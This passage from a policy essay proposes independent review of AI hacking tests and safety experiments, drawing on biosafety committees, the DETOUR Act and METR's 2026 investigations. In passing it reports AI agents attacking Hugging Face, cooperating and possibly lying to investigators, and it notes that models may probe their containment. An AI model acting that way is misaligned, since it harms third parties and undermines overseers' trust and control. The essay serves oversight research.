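An independent reviewer with every necessary power may still be bad at spotting danger. Companies can test this directly by mixing deliberately flawed test plans with real ones. GAO did this on a tiny scale in 2009, when it sent three ethics boards a study plan for a fake medical device. Airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into the scans that baggage screeners see. An AI developer might submit a plan for a hacking exercise that describes the model as offline, but attach a configuration file that leaves it connected.

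How many flawed plans would a company need to estimate its miss rate to within ten percentage points? For 95% confidence, the usual approximation is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ 0.1²

Here *n* is the number of flawed plans and *p* is the true miss rate. Nobody knows *p* in advance, so assuming 50% is safest because it requires the largest sample. Then *n* is 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or just over 96, so the company needs 97 plans. Halving the margin of error roughly quadruples the number of plans needed.

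| True miss rate | Flawed plans needed for ±10 points | For ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 | 139 |
| 30% | 81 | 323 |
| 50% | 97 | 385 |

The company would also need sound plans for comparison. If it used 97 plans of each kind, and three reviewers spent two hours each on every plan, the reviews would take 1,164 hours, or about seven months of one person's work. A large developer could spare that time, but a small evaluation company probably couldn't.

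A smaller test, using 30 flawed plans, could answer the simpler question of whether reviewers miss fewer than 10% of such plans. Reviewers who miss 10% have only a 4% chance of catching all 30 (0.9³⁰), so a perfect score would suggest that the true miss rate was lower.

Planted plans contain only dangers that a tester has thought of, so reviewers could do worse on something new, such as the agents' cooperation in July. Reviewers may also be more alert if they know that some plans are fake.

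Developers have already let outsiders test other safeguards in this way. In 2026, METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. Both exercises uncovered new weaknesses. Testing human reviewers similarly would be more awkward, but companies seem to have as much reason to look for failings in their review committees as in their software.

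### The precedent of pathogen research

Biologists have long had committees that consider how experiments might affect people outside the laboratory. In the early 1970s, scientists who had learned to splice genes worried about what they might create. They voluntarily paused some experiments and met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to discuss the risks. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines the following year.

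An institution that takes NIH money for this kind of research must have an institutional biosafety committee, which oversees all such work there, whoever pays for it. The committee must have at least five members, including at least two with no other tie to the institution, compared with at least one on an IRB. These outside members represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment.

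A researcher tells the committee which organisms and genes the project will use and what the team will do with them. The committee sets the level of containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench at level 1 to a sealed facility at level 4, and checks that the staff and building are suitable. How much permission a project needs depends on the danger:

- A few experiments, such as making a microbe resist a drug that doctors need to control it, require approval from both the committee and NIH.
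- Most genetic work with organisms that cause human disease needs the committee's approval before it starts.
- Some lower-risk work can begin as soon as the researcher notifies the committee.
- The safest work is exempt.

Under this system, even the most dangerous research could be finished before government advisers reviewed it. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams revealed that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Government advisers argued for months over whether the teams should publish the details, but the experiments were already complete, so the advisers could not make them safer. The computing conferences that received papers on Encore and the Linux patches had the same problem.

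In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a special pre-funding review for projects expected to create more dangerous versions of potential pandemic pathogens. By early 2023 it had reviewed only three projects. Such research may be rare, or few of the relevant projects may have reached the reviewers. GAO criticised the policy for not explaining when a researcher should "reasonably" anticipate creating such a pathogen.

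A 2022 dispute showed how much review depends on who is required to seek it. Boston University researchers combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. The university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission both approved the work. Officials at the NIH, which had funded some of the team's other research, said they should have been told beforehand. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself and had no duty to tell them. The city's role is a useful example for AI because a public body outside the university had to approve the experiment before it began.

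There is little evidence on how well biosafety committees perform. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a campaign group, asked committees across the United States for their minutes and found that many seldom met or could not produce useful records. It later revealed that Texas A&M University had not reported a worker's 2006 infection with *Brucella*, a dangerous bacterium. The government suspended the university's research on such pathogens, and the university paid $1 million. These cases show that outsiders with access to records can find serious failures, but not what share of harmful experiments committees miss. Since June 2025 NIH has required institutions to post their committees' minutes online, but no AI developer posts minutes of its internal reviews.

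Stricter US rules for dangerous pathogens were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make pathogens more harmful, and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the rules. Violators could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. Officials missed the September deadline, so researchers began 2026 with the pause still in force and no permanent rules to replace it.

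AI developers could copy the outside members, the graded permissions and the published minutes. Containment methods transfer less well because a model, unlike a virus, may study its surroundings for weaknesses and share them with other models. Biologists also usually know which organism they are starting with, whereas an evaluator often runs a test to find out what the model can do. NIH's influence comes from its grants, which the largest AI companies do not need. AI is easier to control in one respect, since OpenAI could shut down and encrypt the model that attacked Hugging Face, and nobody can do that to an escaped virus.

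### Proposals for outside checks

Congress has considered making companies set up review boards. The U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (DETOUR Act, 2023) would have applied to online services with more than 100 million users in a month. Each company would have needed a board with power to approve, change or refuse certain experiments on users. The company would have had to tell the FTC who sat on the board, what they were paid, what conflicts of interest they had and how they could veto research. Users would have had to give specific consent. Accepting general terms of service, which Facebook cited in defence of the emotion study, would not have counted.

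The company would still have chosen the board, and the bill's definition did not require outside members. A summary from Senator Thune's office (2021) described the board in an earlier version of the bill as "internal". The 2023 bill also covered only research designed to alter users' emotions. The version introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2021 had covered behavioural experiments "of any purpose", which would fit LinkedIn's tests much better. Neither version would have covered a hacking test that involved no users.

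American Action Forum, a policy group, thought the proposal too broad for a different reason. It argued that the bill would massively extend the FTC's authority over how companies design their websites. A House version died in committee, according to LegiScan's *DETOUR Act* (2020). The 2021 Senate bill also died in committee, and the 2023 bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

In July 2026, METR called on AI companies to keep systematic records of serious misbehaviour by their agents and to have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would examine what the agents did, including whether they deceived people, worked together or would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators would also examine possible causes,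 such as whether training rewarded the behaviour, and whether the company's planned fixes would work.

Investigators would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In the deepest investigations, they would also train models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour under investigation disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with a shorter first report to establish the basic facts.

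METR's own inquiry at OpenAI fell well short of this. METR spoke in depth with nine researchers but could not run the main model, which OpenAI had blocked access to. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, then added most of the rest after METR pointed out gaps. The AI agents that helped METR with the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had lied.

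Other evaluators want to be present during development, before anything goes wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that checking the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face problem because it arose much earlier in development. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they assess.

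Reviewers who see the evidence may still be unable to publish it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the evidence could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose Anthropic's cuts, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

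All these arrangements depend on the company's consent. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents. Reuters (2026) reported in July that members of Congress had proposed letting federal authorities halt AI models and requiring security audits by accredited firms. According to CFO Dive, another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Commerce Department suspend a model's development if it found an "imminent catastrophic risk". A routine test that endangers one company would probably not meet that threshold.

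### The case against stricter review

Delay is a serious problem when the experiments are about safety. If a team waits a month for permission to test whether a new model deceives people, colleagues may spend that month using the model without knowing whether it does. As a compromise modelled on biosafety's graded permissions, developers could give standing approval to tests in sealed environments and save full review for those with live connections, missing safeguards or a model new to the test. Reviewers could also work to a deadline, after which the test could start offline.

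Review can also turn into paperwork, as it sometimes has at IRBs and security conferences. This worry predates the current generation of AI. *Beyond IRBs* (Gray, 2015) describes a workshop where more than 60 academics and industry researchers discussed how criticisms of IRBs could inform company reviews. A longer form would probably make the problem worse. A few questions with checkable answers would leave reviewers more time to think, and planted plans would show whether they were using that time.

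Each additional reviewer could leak a dangerous result. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Reviewers can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and reading the plan without seeing the results. To judge a hacking test, they need to know what the model can reach and where the company will store any new attack the model finds, but they don't need a copy of the attack.

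Finally, strict rules encourage people to avoid them. If "hacking evaluations" need approval, a hurried team may call its work debugging or split it into pieces too small to qualify. The DETOUR Act's 2023 wording would have had the same problem, since a company could say it designed an experiment to increase clicks, not to alter emotions. Punishing companies for what reviewers find could also make them less willing to allow reviews.

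Developers can make it harder to avoid review by relabelling a project if they base the trigger for review on technical settings instead of the project's stated purpose. A system like OpenAI's Control Room could block any job that ran a powerful model with its safeguards off and a network connection open, whatever the team called it, until a reviewer had approved it. Reviewers could also inspect a random sample of the jobs that did not need approval. Outside contractors often run tests on their own computers, so the developer would have to make the same check a condition of giving them the model.
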